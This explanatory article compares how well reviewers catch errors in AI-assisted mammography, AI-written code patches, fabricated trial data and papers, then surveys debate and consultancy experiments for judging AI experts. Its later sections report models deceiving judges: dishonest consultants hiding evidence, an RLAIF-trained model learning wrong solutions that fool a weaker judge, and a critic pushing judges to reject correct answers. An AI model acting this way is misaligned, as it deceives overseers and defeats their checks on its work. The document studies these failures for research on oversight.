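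Replacing the second reader with AI saved time. It halved the number of ordinary readings, or cut it by 46% after allowing for women whose images still needed two people. The number of arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. If one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

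These arbiters knew when they were dealing with an AI, and no woman's care depended on their decisions. Only one of the 22 had used such software before, and most said afterwards that they "somewhat trusted" it. With regular feedback about which boxes turned out to contain cancer, they might learn when to believe it.

A similar gap between an AI's accuracy and its users' accuracy appears outside imaging. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model working alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, and that others may have asked poor questions, but they tested neither explanation.

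### Trials that show readers the AI's output

Showing readers the AI's output did not make screening worse in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Worse screening would be expected if readers were as easily misled in practice as in the laboratory. The software sent most images to one radiologist and those with high risk scores to two. It also served as a reading aid.

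Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Sánchez summarises the final results, which also cover interval cancers, the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

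The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers they found would presumably have turned up later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers, so its results don't show how many women benefited.

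MASAI also tested triage and the reading aid together, so the radiologists may have done well because they saw the AI's marks, because triage assigned two readers to the images that most needed them, or both. It does show that a programme can let readers see an AI's output and do at least as well as before, with far less work.

Germany's PRAIM study showed the verdict differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed about 462,000 screenings at 12 sites, all with two readers. The software labelled more than half of the images "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, where she could see the label before she started. For the most suspicious images, it showed no label beforehand. If the radiologist read such an image and found nothing, an alert showed her the suspicious area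 and prompted her to reconsider.

The alert appeared in 2,233 cases, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them. After several radiologists discussed these cases, 541 of the women came back for tests, and 204 had cancer. The second reader would have found some of those cancers anyway. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same.

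PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to turn on the AI for each examination, and they seem to have used it more often when the images looked normal. The analysis adjusted for this, but it may not have removed every difference between the groups.

The "normal" label may also have led readers to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one of them was using the AI. They found 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) when neither was using it and the software's classification was hidden. The difference would fit with some radiologists relaxing when they saw the label, as the eye-tracking study suggests they might. However, the numbers are small and unadjusted, and even if the whole difference were real, it would amount to about 16 missed cancers.

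### Trials that hide the verdict during reading

Other studies hid the AI's verdict from the radiologists until they had given their own. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the software read each mammogram independently, and radiologists met to discuss the ones it flagged, even when both human readers had seen nothing wrong. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

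In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the two human readers of 15,356 German screenings. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, which became available at the meeting where they discussed suspicious cases. The AI added 861 cases to those meetings, which led to 149 more recalls and the detection of 10 more cancers, an increase of 9.5% in cancers found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type, so the human readers were still needed.

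GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland, hid the AI's results most strictly. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) let no one see the results until the ordinary double reading and arbitration had finished. Staff then reviewed the 1,345 women whom the software would have recalled but the human process had not. They recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening.

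Arbiters had already cleared four of those 11 women during routine screening. The AI's flags led people to correct their colleagues' mistaken overrules, which is the reverse of what happened in London.

Nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less, and about 90% took no more than a minute. When reviewers rejected a flag, the most common reason (54%) was that nothing had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The same type of evidence may have misled some of the London arbiters. The 11 cancers caught in GEMINI are confirmed, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 rejected flags were right, because the three-year follow-up is not complete.

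The extra reviews raised the recall rate by 11.3% and added work. De Vries and colleagues calculated that combining these reviews with AI triage could keep recalls level and cut readings by up to 31%. They simulated the triage, so this estimate assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if the AI actually decided which images got a second look.

### Does the evidence favour hiding the AI's verdict?

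None of these trials tested the same software both with its verdict hidden and with its verdict shown. The table compares their main results.

| Study | People reading each mammogram | When they saw the AI's verdict | Change in cancers found | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two | During reading | +29% | 2.2% of women, against 2.0% (interim result) |
| PRAIM | Two | "Normal" labels before reading, alerts after | +17.6% | −2.5% |
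| ScreenTrustCAD | One | After reading | +4% | −4% |
| German third-reader study | Two | At the meeting on suspicious cases | +9.5% | +22% |
| GEMINI, extra reviews only | Two | After double reading and arbitration | +10.4% | +11.3% |

The largest gains come from the two studies that showed readers the AI's output, but the comparison is weak because the software, the countries and the number of human readers all differed. Arbitration also left fewer cancers for the AI to find in GEMINI than in PRAIM, where an alert could appear after a single reader had judged the scan normal. The size of the average benefit is also uncertain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised or paired trials and estimated a 13% increase in detection, with a margin of error from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. Studies with weaker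 designs gave a larger and more precise estimate of 22%, as one would expect if differences between the groups were inflating the results.

The case for hiding the AI's verdict rests mainly on the small experiments in which readers followed the AI when it was wrong. Those experiments are compatible with MASAI's good results because modern software is usually right. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI misses 11 of every 100 cancers, as it did in the German third-reader study, and seeing its output reduces readers' detection of those 11 from 71% to 39%. Readers would then miss three or four more cancers. If the AI's marks help them find another four or five of the remaining 89, they still find more cancers overall. Hiding the verdict would avoid the loss, but it would also give up the gain unless readers could see the verdict later and reconsider.

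So when people see the verdict probably matters more than whether they see it. There is a good argument for showing the radiologist the AI's opinion only after she has recorded her own, as PRAIM did for suspicious images. That keeps her first reading independent and still lets her use the AI to catch something she missed. There is no good evidence yet that this finds more cancers than showing her the AI's opinion from the start.

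It also leaves the problem of reviewers wrongly overruling the AI. The London arbiters looked at the images before they saw the AI's boxes and still dismissed most of the early cancers it had flagged. PRAIM's radiologists accepted nearly half of their alerts, while GEMINI's reviewers recalled only 4% of the women they looked at again. This may be partly because PRAIM's software issued alerts for only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, while GEMINI's flagged almost 15% of women for recall. Reviewers who have just rejected 20 false alarms in a row could easily reject the next flag too. Raising the threshold would reduce that risk, but the software would then flag fewer of the faint cancers that people miss.

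A British trial called EDITH should provide better evidence. According to its entry in the public trial register ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it will include 660,000 women and randomly assign clinic days at about 30 centres to one of three arrangements. The first is standard double reading. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers after a person has read the images. In the third, the AI goes first and people know its verdict, with one person reading the low-risk images and two reading the high-risk ones. The two AI groups differ in when people see the verdict, but also in how many people read the images. The main analysis will compare each of them only with standard reading.

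The trial had started in Cambridgeshire by 23 November 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028. The first results will cover cancers detected and women recalled. Figures for interval cancers will require at least three more years of follow-up.

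## What do reviewers of code and research papers miss when they only read?

People who review code and research papers usually have less evidence than a second radiologist, who examines the same images as the first. A code reviewer reads the program but may never run it, and a journal's reviewer reads an account of an experiment, usually without the raw data. Careful readers find many errors in both fields, including some that automated tests miss. But they often miss bugs that appear only in unusual conditions, and they are unlikely to notice invented data when the summary is plausible.

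### What a code reviewer has to work with

Most software teams require a second programmer to approve a change before it joins the main program. The author submits a pull request, which shows the changed lines next to the old ones and includes a description of the change's purpose. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta, where engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day. Automated tools check that the program still builds, scan the code for suspicious patterns and run the existing tests. The reviewer reads the change, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for corrections.

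Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly £50. An AI agent reports that it has fixed the bug. The change looks right to the reviewer because the agent replaced "more than 50" with "at least 50" in one line and all the tests pass. But a customer with a £5 voucher may still pay the wrong delivery fee if another part of the program subtracts the voucher too early, and the reviewer can't discover that by reading the changed line.

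To reinvestigate, she would have to run the shop's software with several orders, including some with vouchers, and write new tests for cases the old ones left out. She could also fix the bug herself without looking at the agent's patch, then compare how the two versions behave. That would be the closest equivalent to a blinded reading, and it would take about as long as the original job.

Code review used to be more demanding. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which used trained moderators, checklists and meetings. Fagan reported that inspectors sometimes found up to 80% of the errors before testing began. Later researchers found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, and teams gradually dropped the meetings. Reviewers now usually work alone and finish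 within a day. They often don't know why the author made a change or how it behaves when the program runs, and working this out remains their main difficulty.

### Reading compared with testing

In the early 1980s, Basili and Selby compared people who read code with people who ran it (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). The participants, 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, looked for 34 faults in four small programs. The original programmers had made many of these faults, and the researchers planted others.

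Each participant worked on three programs, and the experiment compared three methods:

- Code readers worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
- Functional testers chose inputs based on the specification, ran the program and checked the results.
- Structural testers studied the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

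The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and found them faster. They found more by functional testing than by structural testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing. In the other group, no method did better than the rest. The programs contained no explanatory comments, which probably put the readers at a disadvantage.

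Readers were better at finding interface faults, where parts of a program pass information to each other incorrectly. Functional testers were better at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. Readers also estimated most accurately how many of the faults they had found, and functional testers least accurately. That accuracy matters when deciding whether to stop checking, because a tester whose inputs all produce correct results can easily think the program is fine.

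The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary code review beats testing. The readers had to work out for themselves what the whole program did before comparing it with the specification, which is much closer to reinvestigating than skimming a few changed lines is. The programs were also short enough to read in full. Nobody can read all of a large company's software, and a change there may affect code the reviewer has never seen.

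### Comments from earlier reviewers

Code reviewers can usually see one another's comments, so anyone who arrives after the first is doing a primed check. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether this does any harm, since a comment about one kind of bug might draw the next reviewer's attention to that kind and away from others. In a separate psychological test, 70% of their 85 developers showed availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, so they seemed likely to have this problem.

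Spadini and colleagues found that an earlier comment about a bug could remind code reviewers to look for something they would otherwise have overlooked, without making them less likely to find other types of bug. In English mammography, by contrast, second readers seemed to copy their colleagues' mistaken recalls. One difference may be that a code comment identifies a particular problem in a particular line, so the next reviewer can check whether it is there.

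However, the experiment was about comments that reported bugs, so it doesn't show whether reviewers relax when they see that a trusted colleague has already approved the change. That is the more worrying possibility when the colleague has missed something.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail the review

Automated tests are an easy way to run a program, which raises the question of how much a reviewer can add once a patch has passed them. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, reports an experiment on this question in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The patches were written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses tests to decide whether an AI has solved each one.

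METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI patches from three projects, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the original problem.

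To measure the inconsistency, METR had also slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. If the original decisions were right, the maintainers wrongly rejected nearly a third, though many of their objections were small. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Standards may also have risen since the projects first accepted these patches.

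The maintainers had to review by reading because the projects' automated checks no longer worked on such old versions of the code. Without those checks, they may have reported some bugs that weren't real. The AI systems got only one attempt at each patch, without the feedback that a human programmer would normally receive, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. So although the experiment shows that experienced readers object to many things that tests don't measure, it doesn't show that half of what today's agents write is unacceptable.

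Tests can also reject a good patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so a different but equally good fix can fail them. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

### What AI reviewers find

As AI agents write more code, many teams now use other AI systems to review it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how many bugs these reviewers catch. They started with bugs that people had reported and fixed in open-source projects, then traced each one to the pull request that appeared to have introduced it. They kept only the bugs that a language model judged detectable from the code change itself, and had AI reviewers examine the remaining 174 pull requests.

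The best systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs by reading the changes without running the program. Each model did 3 to 13 percentage points better when it criticised and revised its own review than when it wrote only one draft, so some of the missed bugs were visible on a second reading. In their revised reviews, the two GPT-5 models caught nearly half of the most serious bugs.

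A third is a low catch rate, but these were difficult cases. The sample included only bugs that had got past whatever human review the projects carried out, so we can't use the results to judge whether AI reviewers are better or worse than human ones. The scoring was also approximate, since language models decided whether each review had identified the bug, and three human experts who labelled a sample of the comments often disagreed.

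Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, even though the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A programmer reading these comments could easily think the reviewer was doing a good job, because a helpful comment on one line doesn't reveal a missed bug in another. Something similar may happen when people review with an AI's help. Kamalı and colleagues cite research finding that these reviewers raised more minor issues but found no more of the serious defects.

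### When an AI reviewer can run the code

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave AI reviewers the full program and let them run it and write their own tests. The reviewers examined 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches had passed the original tests, but after applying stricter tests and rechecking the results, Shen and colleagues classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

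Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. That made 810 reviews.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% |
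| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% |

Even with access to the running program, the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. One reason is that the reviewers didn't always use that access. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews, and Sonnet ran none in 34. In 216 of the 232 reviews that ended in rejection, the reviewer backed the rejection with an input that produced the wrong result or a command that demonstrated the problem.

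The reviews were cheap, at about 12 cents each for Opus at high effort, and they helped somewhat. About one in six Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. If a team received patches in that proportion, 83% of all the patches would be correct, compared with 91% of those Opus approved at high effort.

The reviewers had found many of the defects that they let through. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their written feedback, another 64 described part of it, and 106 raised no concern. A programmer who read the feedback, and not just the word "pass", could have seen these warnings and investigated further.

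It is less clear that the reviewers were wrong to pass these patches. Shen and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the original problem description called for the behaviour that the stricter tests checked for. The answer was yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32, and unclear for most of the rest. The reviewers may have noticed a defect and reasonably decided that fixing it wasn't part of the job. If we leave out the 32 doubtful patches, Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the remaining 23. That is a small sample, and the language model may also have misjudged what the problem required.

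The rejections of correct patches are just as hard to judge. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer found a real defect that was also in the project's official fix. These rejections count as false overrules because the official fix set the standard, but a careful programmer might have been glad to hear about the defects.

Remembering the official solution didn't seem to help. Opus had evidently seen many of these fixes in its training data, since it could often reproduce them from the problem description alone. In reviews that appeared to rely on such memories, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, much as a person doing a primed check may look for confirmation of an answer she already has. It is also possible that the problems it remembered simply had harder patches to judge. (An AI reviewer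 may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.)

### Giving reviewers more to check

Code reviewers have limited time, and extra material takes up some of it. Meta discovered this when it introduced an AI tool that reads a reviewer's comment and suggests a patch to address it. The tool was supposed to save time for the programmer responding to the comment. In a randomised trial in October and November 2024, pull requests spent 5.5% longer in review when the AI patches were visible, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at the code. Maddila and colleagues found that the reviewers were checking the AI's suggestions.

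Meta then hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them, but still showed them to the authors. In a second trial, this version had no significant effect on review time.

This met Meta's goal of making sure that the tool didn't slow anyone down. But the trials measured time and didn't count errors, so Meta could easily have removed a useful check without noticing. Automated checks had already screened most of the suggestions, so the reviewers' extra work may have been unnecessary. It may also have stopped some bad patches that only their authors now look at.

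### False data in medical trials

A journal's reviewers usually receive a manuscript with its tables and figures. They rarely reanalyse the raw data or repeat the experiment. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, tried to find out what this misses. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020), he examined all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained the spreadsheet of each patient's measurements.

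He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet and in 6 (2%) of the 373 without one. He judged 40 trials in the first group (26%) and 3 in the second (1%) so badly flawed that a journal would have had to retract them, and he called these "zombie" trials.

Carlisle searched the spreadsheets for repeated sequences of numbers, impossible values and suspicious patterns in the final digits. Published summaries contain few such clues. He was already known for detecting fraud from summaries alone, by calculating whether the average ages, heights and weights of the patient groups were too similar or too different to be due to chance. But 61 of the 73 trials in which he found false data would not have stood out on that test.

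The journal didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when he was suspicious of a trial, for example because its results were incredible or the same authors had submitted false data before. He obtained 16 in this period, and 8 contained false data. The other 137 came after the journal began routinely asking for data from the countries that submitted the most trials. About 43% of these had false data, so including the 16 suspicious trials barely changed the overall rate of 44%.

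Those countries might have had more false data than others, which would also exaggerate the difference between trials with and without spreadsheets. Carlisle's counts by country allow a fairer comparison. Among trials from the five countries that submitted the most, he found false data in 5 of the 166 that he read without a spreadsheet before March 2019, and in 43 of the 99 that came with one afterwards. Unless researchers in all these countries began to falsify much more data, the spreadsheets must explain most of the increase.

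Still, 44% isn't a good estimate for medical trials in general. The sample came from one journal and included many trials that the journal would never have published. Carlisle also counted incorrect calculations and duplicated entries as false data, whether or not anyone had been dishonest. He made the judgements alone, knew where each trial came from, and acknowledged that he may have been biased against some countries.

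The spreadsheets didn't reveal everything either. In one, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only when he was editing the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. In another case, three trials by one group of authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight altered. He discovered this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together. He could rarely tell whether a single number was true, so he would probably have missed data invented carefully enough to avoid suspicious patterns.

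Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, went back to 209 of the trials from the later part of this period. Earlier checks had identified 35 of them as bad enough to retract, and the journal had patient-level data for all 35. This is partly circular, because it was hard to identify such a trial without seeing its data. But Bramley and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a reader could have used without the data, and found none that were reliable.

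They also tried the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, a standard method for judging the quality of a trial. The person who applied it didn't know which trials had the worst problems, and rated 12 of the 35 worst trials (34%) and 12 of the 27 with milder problems (44%) as "high risk". The tool is meant to identify weaknesses in how researchers designed and ran a trial, but people who invent their data can describe an excellent design.

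Carlisle spent hours checking some of the spreadsheets and more than 24 hours on one, which belonged to a trial that the journal had already published. He had edited that paper through five revisions without seeing the data. Once he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, he saw that someone had copied whole blocks of them.

Asking for the data takes much less work, and it has some effect even if nobody analyses it. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested data and statistical code for 68 trials and received data for 59, but complete code for only 24. Six groups of authors replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts, and another group withdrew its paper. These authors had presumably checked their work again because they expected somebody else to check it.

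### AI reviewers of research papers

Reviewers often reach different verdicts even when they agree about what they are reading. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because of this, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, assessed the quality of AI reviewers' individual criticisms rather than whether their verdicts matched those of people.

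Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the others came from three AI models that had access to the manuscripts, supplementary files and any submitted code. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

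| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, and any of these could lead an editor to reject sound work. But a larger share of the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were important. This may be partly because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and often included small points about wording or presentation.

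About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no equivalent in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. Some may have come from files that the human reviewers never opened. Three-quarters of the papers came with code, and Kim and colleagues note that human reviewers often lack the time to inspect it. But the main results don't separate criticisms based on code from those based on the text, so we can't tell how much access to the code helped. The AI reviewers also had trouble keeping track of material spread over many files.

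Adding more AI reviewers would bring in fewer new criticisms than adding more people. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, against 3% for two human reviewers. Nobody knows how many errors the 82 papers contained, so the study can't show what share of the errors AI or human reviewers caught.

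### Which errors show in the text

A few of the worst trials in Carlisle's audit had problems that a reader could catch without a spreadsheet. One reported 32 percentages, all of which corresponded to even numbers of patients. Another gave 23 p values, which measure how surprising a result would be if the treatment had no effect, and 21 of them were wrong. A third included graphs copied from a published paper. The evidence of these problems was on the page or in another publication, but most false data leave no such evidence.

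| Type of error | Where a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, contradictory figures, copied material | In the text |
| Code that is hard to maintain or ignores a project's conventions | In the text, if she knows the project |
| Parts of a program that don't fit together | In the text, if she reads all the parts involved |
| Failure on an unusual input | By running the program with that input, or sometimes by careful reading |
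| Duplicated or clumsily invented patient records | Usually only in the raw data |
| Carefully invented records | In new evidence from outside the file, such as hospital records |
| A good solution to the wrong problem | By asking the person who set the task |

Reading code and running it work best together, because a reader can notice what to test. One paper that Kim and colleagues used described a method for simulating how molecules move. A human reviewer suggested comparing it with another well-known method. An AI reviewer read the code and saw that one calculation had no protection against a kind of input that the simulation was likely to produce. It then tried the calculation on such an input, and the program failed.

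## How accurate is a judge who sees only the arguments of AI models?

A judge in the experiments below usually has only what AI models (or people standing in for them) tell her, plus a few extracts that they choose, whereas reviewers of code and research papers can read the code or the paper. The best results come from questions about short stories. When two models argued for opposite answers, people who hadn't read the story chose the right one 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. When a single model argued for an answer that might be wrong, they were right 78% of the time. Arguments help much less when the judge can see all the material but lacks the knowledge or skill to decide, and some language models acting as judges do worse after reading them.

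### How the experiments work

To score a judge, researchers need questions with known answers that she can't work out alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about old science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters in length. It kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge saw the question and two possible answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. General knowledge is little help with a made-up story, so nearly all the judges started by giving each answer close to a 50% chance.

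Suppose in one story a ship's engineer smashes the radio, and the question is why. The two possible answers are that he wants to stop the captain from surrendering, which is correct, and that he has gone mad.

In a debate, two experts who have read the story each defend one answer. They write their opening statements at the same time, using up to 750 characters each, of which up to 250 can be quotation. Software highlights the quotations that match the story word for word, so the judge knows they are genuine. One expert quotes the engineer muttering to himself, and the other quotes the captain drafting a message to the enemy. The judge says how likely she thinks each answer is and asks whether the engineer had seen the message. Both experts reply, and each can attack what the other has said. The judge can stop after any round and give her final answer. If both experts quote as much as they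 are allowed, one round reveals 1.8% of an average story.

In a consultancy, the judge talks to one expert, who has to defend an answer picked at random. He gets twice as much space as each debater, so the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate. If he has to defend the wrong answer, he can quote three genuine passages of muttering and never mention the captain's message. The judge knows he may be misleading her. But if she asks what the captain was doing that evening, he can reply with a harmless, true detail, and nobody else is there to tell her about the message.

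The judge's score rewards her for reporting her doubts honestly. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round she asked for. With no extra rounds, she scores −1 if she gives the right answer 50%, −0.15 if she gives it 90%, and −3.3 if she gives the wrong answer 90%.

### What an opponent adds

The first clear success for debate came in an experiment with human debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, who took turns as experts and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They could reasonably be expected to reach at most about 92.5%, because the experts thought some of the official answers were debatable or plainly wrong.

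Consultants showed their judges more evidence than debaters did. The average judge saw 5.8% of the story in a consultancy and 3.5% in a debate, and consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds against 2.7. All those extra extracts were genuine, yet consultants who were defending the wrong answer still fooled the judge 40% of the time. The average score in consultancy was −1.24, so a typical judge would have done better to say "50/50" at the start and leave. (In debate it was −0.89.)

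Michael and colleagues then went through the mistakes, of which there were about 25 in each format. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is the weakness of the auditor who has only the agent's reasons and its chosen extracts, and an opponent can repair it by quoting the missing passage. But the opponent has to notice that passage and use it. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest expert had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% she stopped after one round, before either expert could answer the other. (A single mistake could have several causes.)

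Replacing the human experts with OpenAI's GPT-4 removed the advantage of debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. It also tended to repeat quotes.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate to work with language models (LLMs) as the experts. A newer version of GPT-4 wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument. The judges were 21 people and several language models.

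| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 89% in the first row comes from an earlier study, in which different people answered a wider set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every careful reader got right, so readers would probably have scored higher on these. The row therefore probably understates the gap between judging a debate and reading the story. The comparison is fairer for the language model, which read the full story in one version of the experiment. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading, but the model still made about three times as many mistakes as when it read the story.

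Letting human judges question the debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. When they couldn't ask questions, the judges were at least 75% sure of their answer in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those. Their confidence would therefore help someone decide which cases need a closer look.

### Why persuasive consultants do harm

Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the experts were by changing the model and the number of drafts. The judge became less accurate as consultants got better at convincing her, but more accurate as debaters did.

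Consultants defend the right answer half the time, so a judge's accuracy is the average of how often she believes the right ones and how often she disbelieves the wrong ones. Suppose she believes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which makes her correct 80% of the time. If consultants become more persuasive with practice and those figures rise to 95% and 50%, her accuracy falls to 72.5%, because the honest consultants had less room to improve than the dishonest ones. If consultants always convinced her, she would be correct 50% of the time.

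That is roughly what happened with the models. Developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, so from the start they argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that picking the best of many drafts helped the wrong side more because it produced deceptive arguments that the models wouldn't normally have used.

The judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the honest side wins, so making both debaters better raises her accuracy if the honest side gains more. The honest side did gain more in a tournament between 20 debaters. A debater with the wrong answer has to explain away the passages its opponent finds, and a stronger opponent presumably finds more passages that are hard to explain away.

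Training a model to win puts much more pressure on a judge than choosing the best of 16 drafts does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model is rewarded according to another's verdicts. A Google model was trained on competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions without being given the correct answers.

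When the judge saw only the solution, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic, trained alongside the model, argued against each solution. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

The critic had to keep its objections within limits of up to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. An opponent therefore protects the judge from approving wrong answers, but it can also learn to persuade the judge to reject correct ones.

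### What verified quotes can and can't do

The experiments with stories depend heavily on the software that checks quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, an expert with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

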